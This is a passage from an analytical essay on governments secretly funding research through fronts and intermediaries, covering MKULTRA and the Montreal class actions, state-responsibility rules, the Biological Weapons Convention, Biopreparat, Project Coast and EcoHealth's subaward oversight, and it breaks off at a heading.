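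Some of MKULTRA's financial papers survived because of a filing irregularity. They should have stayed with the project files, but in 1970 the budget section sent them to a records centre outside Washington. The staff who destroyed the project files in 1973 missed them, as did the staff who searched for records for the Senate in 1975. In March 1977 Frank Laubinger, a CIA employee answering Freedom of Information Act requests, found seven boxes of them after checking all the branch's lists of retired records, including the budget section's.

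In 1975 the CIA had told the Senate of more than 30 universities and institutions. Two years later, with the records in the boxes, it could name 80. The boxes held mostly vouchers, approvals and accounts, with occasional project proposals. These records showed whom the CIA had paid but seldom what the researchers had done. They did not name the people who had been given drugs without knowing it, so the government could not simply write to the victims.

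Destroying the files therefore did the most harm to the people with the strongest claim to an explanation. In *Kronisch v. United States* (1998), a suit over a man who believed that Gottlieb had drugged him in a Paris café in 1952, a federal appeals court held that a jury could treat the destruction as evidence against Gottlieb, who was responsible for it. This remedy helps only someone who already suspects what happened and whom to sue. Investigators may still find payment records after the project file is gone, because these are often kept in a different office from the scientific records and under a different retention rule.

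### Deniability as a purpose

The secrecy about MKULTRA's funding was meant to let the sponsor deny its involvement, as well as to protect the findings. Plausible deniability originated in NSC 10/2, a 1948 directive of the US National Security Council that required covert operations to be planned so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them" if they were exposed. The Church Committee concluded that this idea, intended to protect the country from the diplomatic consequences of exposure, had come to shield the president and his senior staff from responsibility for their own decisions.

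Whom a government is hiding research from matters in judging its motives. If it doesn't want a rival to know which drugs it is studying, its parliament could review that reason for secrecy in a closed session, but it has no such reason for hiding the research from parliament itself. When asked whether MKULTRA had been deliberately kept from the president and Congress, Turner replied only that the CIA had no evidence either way. The agency lacked evidence because it had kept few records, which shows how concealment meant for outsiders can also leave an organisation unsure of what it did.

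Neither motive required nominal sponsors for most of the work. Kennedy thought that much of the research could have gone through the National Institute of Mental Health. If he was right, the agency hid its funding of some studies when it did not need to, perhaps because using a single channel was convenient, or because grants for innocuous work made the others less conspicuous.

### Attempts to obtain names and compensation

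The lawyer John Sims and the physician Sidney Wolfe asked the CIA in 1977 for the names of the researchers and institutions. The agency released the names of institutions that agreed to it, but withheld the names of 21 others and of all the researchers. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985) the US Supreme Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom the director had statutory power to protect, and that he could also withhold an institution's name if it might help someone identify a researcher.

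A lower court had tried to limit that protection to sources the CIA could not reasonably have expected to provide the information without a promise of confidentiality. The Supreme Court rejected the limit because a spy agency that had to argue in court over each source would find it hard to recruit any. This reasoning is persuasive for a scientist who helped on condition of secrecy, but much weaker for one who never knew that the CIA was paying, since he had been promised nothing and the risk of exposure could not have put him off. Turner had offered a better reason for protecting such people, which was that they had done nothing wrong and might suffer if exposed. But that is a reason to let each of them choose whether to be named, and the Court left that choice with the director.

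Patients of Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist who directed the Allan Memorial Institute in Montreal, had a little more success. Cameron tried to erase his patients' patterns of thought, a process he called depatterning, using methods that included intensive electroshock and long drug-induced sleep. He then tried to replace those patterns by playing recorded messages over and over. The Society funded part of this work. Val Orlikow, a former patient and the wife of a Canadian member of parliament, sued the United States in Washington in 1980, and others joined her. American law allows some suits against the government for negligence, and in 1988 the judge refused to dismiss the case before trial. The government then settled for $750,000 in all, without admitting liability. In 1992 Canada, whose health department had also funded Cameron, agreed to pay 100,000 Canadian dollars each to 77 former patients,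 again without accepting legal responsibility.

Orlikow's case was settled, so it never produced a judgment on whether a sponsor that pays through a nominal funder owes a duty of care to the patients in the research. That question matters most for later cases.

### The Montreal class action

Julie Tanny, whose father had been one of Cameron's patients, brought a proposed class action in Quebec for everyone depatterned at the institute between 1948 and 1964, and for their families. She named as defendants the United States, Canada, McGill University and the Royal Victoria Hospital, which ran the institute as its psychiatric department. She alleged that the two governments had provided $221,673.95 in total and had also supervised and controlled the experiments.

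The United States asked to be dismissed from the case because one state's courts do not normally judge another state. The Quebec Superior Court's *Judgment on Motion to Dismiss* (2022) granted the request, and Tanny appealed. The Quebec Court of Appeal's *Tanny c. Procureur général des États-Unis* (2023) rejected each of her arguments against this immunity and upheld the decision.

Tanny first argued that Canadian law lets people sue a foreign state over injuries suffered in Canada. But Parliament created that exception to state immunity in 1982, and the CIA's alleged involvement ran from 1957 to 1960. Tanny replied that the victims had discovered the facts only in 2017 or 2018. The court answered that the date of discovery affects the deadline to sue, while immunity depends on when the events took place.

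She then argued that paying for research is a commercial activity, for which a state has no immunity. The court considered both the nature and the purpose of the payments and found that they were not commercial because they served national security after the Second World War. She also argued that the United States should not be able to claim the privileges of a state because it had acted in the guise of a private body, the Human Ecology Fund. The court disagreed, holding that the activities were not commercial "no matter what the vehicle used". It also did not accept that a state loses immunity when its acts are covert or illegal.

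The result is uncomfortable because the United States could pose as a private charity when funding the research and still claim immunity as a sovereign when it was sued. But the ruling is hard to fault legally. If using a private front forfeited immunity, courts would have to hold something like a trial to establish whether a front had been used, and immunity exists to prevent that trial. The ruling also depends heavily on dates. A foreign state whose secretly funded research physically injured patients in Canada today could lose immunity under the 1982 exception, whether or not it had used a front. The Supreme Court of Canada (2024) refused to hear a further appeal, which ended the claim against the United States in the Canadian courts.

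In July 2025 the Superior Court authorised the class action against the remaining defendants: the hospital, McGill and the Canadian government. The hospital sought permission to appeal, arguing among other things that Quebec courts had already rejected two similar suits, *Morrow* and *Kastner*. A single judge of the Quebec Court of Appeal refused on 13 November in *Judgment Rejecting Permission to Appeal* (2025). She reasoned that the earlier suits were ordinary malpractice claims against a doctor, while this one alleged an abusive and systematic experiment that the hospital and McGill had directed and helped to fund.

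That difference matters for outsourced research generally. When each patient sues over each treatment, the institutions can reply that the doctor was not their employee, and the court never examines the arrangement that produced the treatments. A claim about the programme as a whole challenges that arrangement. But authorisation only means the plaintiffs have an arguable case. Canadian Lawyer's *Hôpital Royal Victoria v. Tanny* notes that the courts have awarded no damages at this stage, and each member of the class will still have to prove that they were a victim.

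Many of them could fail because of delay. In October 2025 the Quebec Superior Court dismissed a separate suit by Alison Steel and 50 other relatives of Cameron's patients because they had sued too late (*Judgment Dismissing Steel Action*, 2025). Quebec gives people three years to sue from when they know enough of the facts. The relatives said that *Kastner* and a 1986 government report had led them to believe they had no legal case, and that they had realised otherwise only after a news article in 2017. The judge expressed sympathy but held that a mistake about one's legal rights does not pause the time limit. Those still waiting are old. Lana Ponting, one of the two lead plaintiffs in the class action, was 16 when a judge sent her to the institute for "disobedient" behaviour in April 1958, according to the BBC's *At 16, I was experimented on by the CIA*.

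### Whom the arrangement protected

The disguise kept the CIA's name out of public discussion of these studies for about two decades, but once the files surfaced, the agency admitted its role to the Senate. Its reputation suffered badly, probably more than if it had openly funded the harmless studies. In court, the law on intelligence sources and state immunity protected the agency, but it could claim either protection only by acknowledging that it had been the sponsor. The disguise helped the agency mainly through delay, as files disappeared, witnesses died and deadlines passed.

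None of the officials was prosecuted for the experiments. In 1953 Frank Olson, an army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window about a week after CIA staff gave him LSD without his knowledge. Dulles sent those responsible letters criticising their judgement, but the letters did not go into their personnel files. Deniability protected the officials as intended, though less because of the nominal sponsors than because the officials had written so little down and later destroyed the records they had.

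The universities and hospitals fared worst of the three relative to what they knew. A nominal sponsor puts a respectable institution between the funder and the public, and the institution is still there after the funder withdraws. McGill and the Royal Victoria Hospital are still defendants in Montreal, while the United States is not. But they housed Cameron and, according to the plaintiffs, helped pay for his work, so they would have had to answer for the treatments even without CIA money. Still, the case suggests that universities have a selfish reason to find out who their funders are.

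### The rule against secret funding and its successors

The first reform came after the magazine *Ramparts* revealed in 1967 that the CIA had secretly funded the National Student Association, the main American student organisation. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee of Nicholas Katzenbach of the State Department, John Gardner, the health and education secretary, and Helms, who was by then running the CIA. They recommended that no federal agency give covert financial support, "direct or indirect", to the nation's educational or private voluntary organisations, and Johnson accepted this as government policy. The committee allowed exceptions where national security overwhelmingly required them, but not for educational, philanthropic or cultural bodies.

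The words "direct or indirect" covered money that passed through a foundation. But the rule was a policy statement, not a statute, so nobody outside the government could enforce it. The Church Committee found that the CIA had read it narrowly. Before the deadline for ending its support, the agency gave some organisations large final payments to support them over the following years. The rule also did not stop the agency from working with individual academics, sometimes without their universities' knowledge, and it did not mention businesses.

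President Gerald Ford then issued an order on intelligence in 1976 that forbade drug experiments on people without written and witnessed consent. Jimmy Carter's 1978 order required intelligence agencies to disclose their sponsorship to appropriate officials of any American company or institution they hired. Agencies could conceal it from companies and other non-academic bodies if this was necessary under procedures approved by the attorney general. In 1981, Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's order with Executive Order 12333, which George W. Bush amended extensively in 2008. It remains the main executive order governing American intelligence.

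Reagan's order is looser than Carter's on contracting. Under section 2.7, intelligence agencies may hire private companies and institutions in the United States and "need not reveal the sponsorship of such contracts or arrangements" if the purpose is authorised intelligence work. The order drops the requirement that company officials normally know about the sponsorship. Contracts with academic institutions are allowed "only with the consent of appropriate officials of the institution". Each agency's internal procedures may be stricter, but the order does not require them to be.

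There are sensible reasons for the permission. An agency that buys satellite parts or rents an office may endanger people if its name is on the invoice, and such secret purchasing involves no deception about research. The rule for universities also answers the main complaint of 1977, that the CIA had used them without their knowledge. Its weakness is that an official, such as a vice-president for research, can consent on the university's behalf while the scientists and the people they interview still believe that the funder is a private foundation. Schulman might therefore have been no better informed under this rule.

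Section 2.10 of the order says intelligence agencies may not "sponsor, contract for, or conduct" research on human subjects except under the health department's guidelines, and researchers must document informed consent as those guidelines require. Because the rule covers sponsoring research as well as conducting it, it would have applied to the CIA's grant to Cameron. Section 2.12 forbids agencies to ask anybody else to do what the order prohibits. The order gives private people no right to sue, so enforcement depends on inspectors general, the attorney general and congressional committees, who can act only on what they find out.

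The more important limit for dangerous-capability research is that section 2.10 protects only human subjects. If an intelligence agency took the ministry's place in the invented chain, nobody would be a research subject, so section 2.10's consent rules would not apply. Under section 2.7 the agency could hire the firm without revealing itself to the firm's engineers or, as far as the order is concerned, to its directors. It would need consent from the university's officials if it contracted with the university, but the order does not specify whether consent is needed when a private company holds the secret contract and hires the university in its own name. A strict reading of section 2.12 would require consent there too, but a lenient reading would let the agency fund the university's work without it, roughly as happened at McGill in 1957.

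## When a state answers for work done by companies and civilian institutes

The immunity that ended Julie Tanny's claim against the United States does not prevent one government from bringing a claim against another under international law, sometimes before an international court. The claimant must show that the conduct counts as the other state's own act, which is called attribution, and that it broke one of that state's obligations. Attribution is hardest to prove when a private company or a civilian institute did the work.

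### The rules on attribution

The usual starting point is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. A state always answers for its own organs, such as an army or a ministry, but only in a few cases for private parties.

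Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison. The International Law Commission's official commentary (2007) gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as an act of the state but whose ticket sales do not. Research usually doesn't involve governmental authority, so a contract laboratory would seldom fall under Article 5 unless the law also gave it a public power, such as enforcing quarantine.

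Article 8 is more useful in cases involving research contractors. It treats private conduct as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that broke the law. A state that gives a contractor lawful instructions is not normally responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully, but it is responsible for what its own officials do in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. A government that wants to limit its legal responsibility therefore has a reason to use a contractor rather than its own laboratory.

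Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. The standard example is Iran's endorsement of the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Admitting that a laboratory exists, or praising its results, would probably not be enough.

Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another state break international law is responsible for that help if the act would also have been unlawful for the helping state. This could apply to a ministry that pays for research at a foreign military institute, but not to help given to a private company.

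None of these rules depends on who owns the shares. The Commission's commentary accepts that a company is legally separate from its owner, even if that owner is a state, unless the separation is "a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion". A front company, which appears independent but secretly acts for someone else, comes close to that description. But the accusing government has to prove it, and the accused state holds most of the evidence.

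### How much control is enough

International courts have disagreed about how closely a state must control a group before the state answers for what the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held the United States responsible for its own part in financing, training and equipping the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. It did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not proved that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

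In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this test as too strict. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian war was an international conflict. They held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The state had to help plan and supervise the group's operations, as well as pay for and equip it, but did not need to direct each operation.

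The dispute returned when Bosnia sued Serbia over genocide. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice kept to effective control. It accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying a war, but thought that using it as a rule of state responsibility stretched the connection between a state and the conduct "almost to breaking point". The court also recognised a separate and even more demanding test, under which a group counts as an organ of a state if it depends on that state so completely that it is only its instrument. The Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the 1995 Srebrenica massacre met neither standard.

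The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), he thought overall control should suffice where the state and the group share a purpose to commit international crimes. His argument seems strong for weapons research. A ministry and a company that already agree on an illegal aim need few detailed orders, and a test that depends on such orders favours sponsors who keep their instructions vague. The objection to overall control is that a state could be held responsible for a crime it neither ordered nor wanted, merely because it supervised the people who committed it.

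### One laboratory under both tests

Suppose a defence ministry provides nine-tenths of a private vaccine laboratory's income and paid for most of its equipment, and the laboratory's director starts to develop a biological weapon. Whether the weapon counts as the ministry's, and so as the state's, depends on what else the ministry did.

| The ministry's role | Effective control | Overall control |
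|---|---|---|
| It pays, and reads an annual report | No | No |
| Its officers help plan and supervise the laboratory's research in general, but the director chose the weapon project himself | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Its officers direct the weapon project | Yes | Yes |

If the ministry ordered the weapon, the state is responsible because of that instruction, regardless of how much control it had over the laboratory. The state would also be responsible if the laboratory were a shell that the ministry had set up, staffed and directed in everything, because the laboratory would then be completely dependent on the ministry. The two tests give different results only in the middle row, but real arrangements often fall there because research sponsors like to approve a programme and let scientists choose the projects. The tribunal devised the overall control test for organised military groups,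 so applying it to a laboratory is an analogy.

The court still found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had violated a separate duty to prevent the genocide. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could definitely have stopped the massacre, only that it had the means to try and "manifestly refrained from using them". The court awarded no compensation for this violation because it was not sure enough that an attempt would have succeeded.

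By the same reasoning, the ministry in the table's first row might answer for failing to act after it read about the weapon in the annual report. The court warned that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention's duty to prevent, not similar duties in other treaties. Still, the approach suits outsourced research well, because it is easier to prove that a sponsor knew about an experiment and had influence than to prove that it directed the work.

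### Duties that extend to private laboratories

The main treaty on biological weapons contains a duty of this kind. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, the Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Under Article I, a member state may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. It may keep biological agents, but only of types and in quantities that have a protective or other peaceful justification. The same culture may be lawful in a vaccine project and unlawful in a weapons project, so an observer who doesn't know who commissioned the work lacks much of the evidence about its purpose. The text does not mention research, and lawyers disagree about when research becomes development.

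Under Article III, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, each state undertakes not to transfer the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". A ministry that sends them through a trading company breaks this rule just as if it had sent them itself. The second half of the Article is narrower. It forbids a state to assist, encourage or induce any "State, group of States or international organizations" to make such weapons, but does not mention private companies.

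Article IV partly fills the gap by requiring each state to prohibit and prevent the development and possession of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. If the vaccine laboratory is on its territory, the state must have a law against what the director is doing and act to stop him, whether or not the ministry knew of the project. An accusing government then does not need to prove effective control, although it would still have to show that the state's precautions were inadequate. National courts would decide the laboratory's own liability to anyone it injured.

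The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) fills the gap more completely. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including the few that have not joined the Convention. States must refrain from "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Chatham House, a British policy institute, counted this as one of three major obligations in the resolution. The other two are to pass and enforce laws against such activity, including financing or assisting it, and to keep domestic controls over the materials, including secure storage and checks on the end users of exports.

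It is unclear whether the resolution covers front companies, because the UN Security Council defined a non-State actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A company that secretly makes weapons for its government acts under the government's authority, but that authority is hard to call lawful if the government has renounced the weapons. This ambiguity may not matter much for a member of the Convention, since the government is itself responsible under Article I when a company acts on its orders.

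### What the absence of inspectors means for hidden ownership

The Convention has no inspectorate. A paper for the Blix Commission (2005), an independent international panel on weapons of mass destruction, called it weak by current standards because it lacks means of verification and enforcement. A suspicious government can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. Members also exchange annual declarations. Since 1991 the forms have included questions about whether industry or universities carry out biodefence work under contract, and what share of the funding they receive. These are the right questions for outsourced research, but nobody checks the answers, and a state with a secret programme will not declare it.

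Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit declared chemical plants, including private ones, and a member can request an inspection of an undeclared site. Inspectors can examine what a plant makes without first establishing who controls it. Under the biological treaty, by contrast, other governments depend mostly on intelligence. They are less likely to watch a place that looks like a commercial laboratory, so hiding who owns it helps a violator avoid suspicion.

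Hidden ownership also makes a legal case harder to win. In the Bosnian case, Serbia withheld parts of its defence council's papers, and the court did not order it to produce them. Judge Al-Khasawneh objected that states often carefully conceal the evidence linking them to an act, and that the papers would probably have made the court's task much easier.

Much of the equipment for making vaccines could also serve a weapons programme, so an inspection that found nothing suspicious might falsely reassure people. The United States made a similar argument in July 2001, when it rejected a draft protocol to add declarations and visits to the Convention. It also feared that the protocol would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. These are good reasons not to rely on inspections alone, but weaker reasons for having no right of access at all, since a violator that expects visitors at least has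 to spend effort on hiding what it does.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its original copies. It also ran the largest known programme that violated the Convention. Part of this programme belonged to Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation of institutes and factories. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), the Soviet authorities created Biopreparat in 1973 as a cover for the military's work.

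Vladimir Pasechnik, the subject of the obituary, had accepted an offer from the defence ministry in 1974 to run his own laboratory. He had an unlimited budget and recruited 400 scientists, supposedly so that Soviet microbiology could compete with the West's. He realised the laboratory's real purpose only after it was running. Officially, it developed vaccines and ways to protect crops.

Under the Commission's Articles, attribution would have been simple. The state owned the institutes and employed the staff, and a directorate of the Soviet General Staff was responsible for the military side of the programme. A state cannot avoid responsibility for one of its organs by labelling it civilian. But foreign governments did not know what the institutes did. When Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated,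 according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and revealed more.

Zilinskas, a specialist in biological arms control, pointed out that the defectors who exposed Biopreparat described the "ostensibly civilian part" of the programme, while the defence ministry ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the highest level. The defectors' accounts are therefore much better evidence of what the institutes did than of who decided on it.

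British and American experts, who knew from Pasechnik's account where to look, visited several of the institutes in January 1991. Their hosts still denied having a weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. His admission settled the main facts, but no court ruled on the breach, and governments dealt with it through diplomacy.

### Project Coast

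South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme, Project Coast, relied on companies that looked private. The two main ones were Delta G Scientific, for chemical work, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, for biological work. *How the taxpayer footed the bill for Project Coast* (Oppermann, 1997) reports that the defence minister, Magnus Malan, and the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, approved the programme in 1983. *South Africa Project Coast* (Bale) describes how the South African Defence Force funded the front companies through "private" bank accounts it had set up for the purpose. The programme also used ordinary commercial firms and university laboratories.

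Wouter Basson, an army doctor who reached the rank of brigadier, managed the project. Bale suggested that it may have had an unofficial chain of command alongside the committee formally in charge. South Africa had joined the Convention in 1975, and an unofficial chain of command would not have helped it much against an international claim. Basson was a serving officer, so the state would answer for what he did in that role even if he went beyond his orders. The companies existed to do the army's work with the army's money, which is about as clear a case as one could expect of the corporate form being used as a device.

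Privatisation made the state's responsibility less clear. Oppermann reported that Roodeplaat's ten shareholders became millionaires when the Defence Force closed the project at the end of 1992 and paid the company's debts to them. The chemicals group Sentrachem took over Delta G in 1993. Once the army had stopped giving orders, work by the companies or their former staff would no longer have counted as the state's, but the state still had a duty to prevent misuse. The Mail & Guardian's *The secrecy of science* (2003) argued that South Africans could expect vigilance from the authorities, because Daan Goosen, who had once run Roodeplaat, had set up a new laboratory to keep and analyse dangerous agents. Goosen had also been one of the scientists who volunteered information about the abuses.

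Government auditors and fraud investigators helped to expose the programme when they began to examine the privatisations in the early 1990s. In 1996 General Georg Meiring, the head of the armed forces, refused to give a special parliamentary committee information about the project. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on a drugs charge and then found trunks of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission later held public hearings in June and July 1998 as part of its *Special Investigation into Project Coast*.

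Basson's trial began in Pretoria in 1999, on charges that included murder, fraud and drug offences. The judge dismissed several conspiracy charges early on because they concerned plans to kill people outside South Africa, and in April 2002 he acquitted Basson of the remaining charges. The Constitutional Court held in 2005 that the conspiracy charges should have stood. Prosecutors could have charged him again but chose not to.

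In December 2013 a committee of the Health Professions Council, which regulates South African doctors, found Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct. It rejected his argument that he had acted as a soldier and not as a doctor. In 2019 a high court set the finding aside because of bias on the committee.

An acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove their case against one man, so it does not clear the state. The International Court of Justice held in the Bosnian case that a state can be responsible for genocide even if no court has convicted an individual. The South African trial was more successful as an inquiry than as a prosecution. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, is the fullest history of the programme and uses evidence from the trial as one of its main sources.

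### The American biodefence projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed secret American projects that mimicked the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. They included a model of a biological bomb, a production facility and a plan to produce a new strain of anthrax. Battelle, an Ohio research contractor, tested the model bomb for the CIA. Officials who were willing to talk helped the journalists expose the projects.

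Washington did not deny that the work was its own. Ari Fleischer, the White House spokesman, said the research fully complied with international agreements (RFE/RL, 2001). Another official statement, collected by the Acronym Institute (2001), called the programme "purely defensive". Because the contractor was acting on the government's instructions, Article 8 would have been enough to attribute its work to the United States. The dispute was over whether the projects broke the Convention.

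The government argued that the work served protective purposes, which Article I permits. A country cannot prepare for an attack it does not understand, and it may have too little intelligence about foreign programmes to design a defence without experiments. The amounts of material could also be too small to be useful in war.

Critics' strongest objection was to the model bomb. Article I allows biological agents for protective purposes, but a separate clause bans weapons and means of delivery without that exception. Defenders could reply that the clause covers only devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and that a model built to measure a threat has a different purpose. This is a reasonable reading, but it makes the legality of a bomb depend on the intentions of whoever ordered it. Any government can describe its intentions as defensive, and outsiders had no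 means of checking. Critics also complained that the United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations. The production facility and the anthrax plan are easier to defend than the bomb, provided the quantities really were small.

Foreign governments said little. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, noted that the news came weeks after Washington had rejected the draft protocol, which European states had strongly supported. American officials said the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Under the protocol, the United States might have had to declare some of the laboratories involved, including a contractor's, and other members could have asked what the work there was for.

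## Grants passed from one institution to the next

The CIA hired Battelle directly, so it knew which laboratory was testing its model bomb. An agency that pays for research through a grant may know less, because the institution that wins the grant can pass part of the money to a second institution, which can pass part of it to a third. This is lawful, and each institution normally signs a written agreement with the next. But the agency deals only with the first institution, so it relies on that institution to supervise the rest.

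### How a federal grant travels

Under American grant rules, an organisation that receives an award directly from a federal agency is the recipient. If it pays another organisation to carry out part of the project, the payment is a subaward and the other organisation is a subrecipient. The organisation that passes the money on is a pass-through entity. *NIH Could Take Additional Actions to Manage Risks Involving Foreign Subrecipients* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that a first-tier subrecipient can make subawards to a second tier, and the second to a third. The agency has no direct relationship with any of these subrecipients.

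The government-wide rules, in part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR 200), require a pass-through entity to tell the subrecipient which federal award the money comes from, pass on the award's conditions, and secure access to the subrecipient's records. The pass-through entity must also assess the subrecipient's risk of breaking the rules, read its financial and performance reports, and follow up any problems.

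These duties do not extend to contractors, which the rules define as businesses that sell goods or services for the buyer's own use. The substance of the arrangement determines whether a firm is a subrecipient or a contractor, whatever the parties call it. If a federal agency funded the invented chain, the firm that trains the model could be either. As a contractor, it would have to deliver what the university ordered, but the university would have no duty to monitor it as a subrecipient.

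The rules cover every kind of federal grant, from road safety to virology, so they are mostly about money and performance. The risk checklist of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people, also dealt mostly with these, including accounting systems, past audits and how fast a subrecipient spent its funds. The question closest to laboratory safety was whether the facilities were adequate.

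### EcoHealth's late report

EcoHealth is the best-documented case of these rules applied to dangerous research. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) is an audit by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It covered three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8.0 million. EcoHealth passed $1.8 million of this to eight organisations as subawards. The largest award, made in May 2014, funded research into the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did part of this work, which included combining genes from different coronaviruses into hybrid viruses called chimeras.

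In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether the pause covered the chimeras. EcoHealth thought it highly unlikely that they would be dangerous, and offered to stop work and tell NIH if any of them grew much better than expected. NIH agreed that the pause did not apply and wrote a version of this offer into the award, with a threshold of more than a one-log (tenfold) increase in growth.

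According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum*, the department's January 2025 decision to exclude EcoHealth from federal funding, NIH accidentally left its condition out of the 2017 award notice. NIH restored the condition in June 2018 with different wording, which required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately but no longer required it to stop the experiments. HHS holds that the condition applied throughout.

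EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started it online that July but did not submit it until 3 August 2021, after NIH had asked for it. The report described an experiment on mice that researchers had altered to resemble humans in some respects. One of the chimeras made the mice sicker than a natural bat virus did, according to a letter from NIH to Congress quoted by The Intercept. NIH concluded that the virus had passed the threshold and that EcoHealth should have told the agency at once.

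EcoHealth disputed this, saying that NIH had misinterpreted the results and that they came from an experiment EcoHealth had already described in its fourth-year report in 2018. It blamed the delay on NIH's online system, which it said had locked it out in July 2019 because NIH had just renewed the grant. It also said that it believed it had complied, because NIH staff had not returned its calls or asked for the report.

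EcoHealth's official explanation, that it was locked out of the system, is weak. NIH found no sign of a lockout in the system's logs, and the auditors found no messages from EcoHealth complaining of one. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, wrote in an October 2021 email that "when it was re-funded, we assumed we didn't need to" file the report. His email suggests that EcoHealth misunderstood the requirement, which is a better excuse than a lockout.

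EcoHealth's argument about the experiment is harder to dismiss. NIH's experts compared the two reports and judged it more likely than not that they described different experiments, which leaves considerable room for doubt. The auditors did not assess the science. They agreed with NIH that putting a result in an annual report is not immediate notification, so EcoHealth would have been at fault even if there was only one experiment. But they also found that NIH had never explained how or how soon EcoHealth should notify it.

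### The laboratory notebooks

The original records could have shown whether there were one or two experiments. In November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for the Wuhan laboratory's notebook entries and electronic files. EcoHealth had no copies, so it forwarded NIH's letter to Wuhan and received nothing. NIH asked again in January 2022, and by October 2024 it still did not have them.

EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop paying the Wuhan institute in April 2020, about 18 months before asking for the notebooks. This is its best defence, because a pass-through entity's main power over a subrecipient is to withhold money, and EcoHealth was already doing that on NIH's orders. The pandemic had also made the laboratory the subject of an international dispute. Until then, EcoHealth and the institute had been in regular contact. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted at least 20 in-person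 meetings between June 2014 and December 2019, with at least one trip to Wuhan a year.

But those visits were also opportunities to ask for copies of the important data while the laboratory was still cooperating. HHS also cited a finding by a House of Representatives subcommittee that Daszak had only forwarded NIH's letter and had never explicitly asked Wuhan for the notebooks. Daszak testified that EcoHealth did not have to hold or produce them.

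The auditors and NIH even disagreed about what the contract provided. The auditors wrote that EcoHealth's subaward agreements let it examine a subrecipient's records, whereas NIH told EcoHealth in 2022 that its agreement with Wuhan lacked the access clause that the regulations require. They may have been judging different wording. The disagreement probably made little practical difference, since such a clause is hard to enforce against a Chinese state laboratory that has stopped replying. Copies of the raw data, delivered with each annual report, would have been more useful than a right to request them later.

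NIH officials told GAO that they had not asked the State Department to help obtain the records, and that they had no formal process for doing so.

### NIH's own failures

NIH could see that the fifth-year report was missing. Departmental policy required the agency to contact EcoHealth within 30 days of the deadline, but the auditors found no evidence that it did so before July 2021, at least two years after the experiment.

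EcoHealth also failed to file the public reports that federal law requires for subawards, and NIH did not notice for more than five years. The figures for subawards in EcoHealth's audited accounts were wrong four years in a row, which should have alerted NIH. EcoHealth said its accountants had advised it to leave them out.

In April 2020 NIH terminated the grant "for convenience", which was not a valid reason under the regulations, and did not tell EcoHealth that it could appeal. EcoHealth appealed anyway. NIH reinstated the grant that July and suspended it in the same letter, citing reports of serious safety concerns at the Wuhan laboratory.

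The financial findings were minor by comparison. The auditors identified $89,171 in improper costs, such as bonuses and tuition fees. EcoHealth said it had repaid the money, about 1% of its NIH awards, although it disagreed with some of the findings.

None of this establishes where Covid-19 came from, which the auditors did not investigate. The Intercept reported that NIH and prominent scientists say the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have caused the outbreak. This is a good reason to rule out the experiments that EcoHealth reported, but not work that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. The oversight was poor whatever the origin of the pandemic, which remains unresolved.

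### Who was punished

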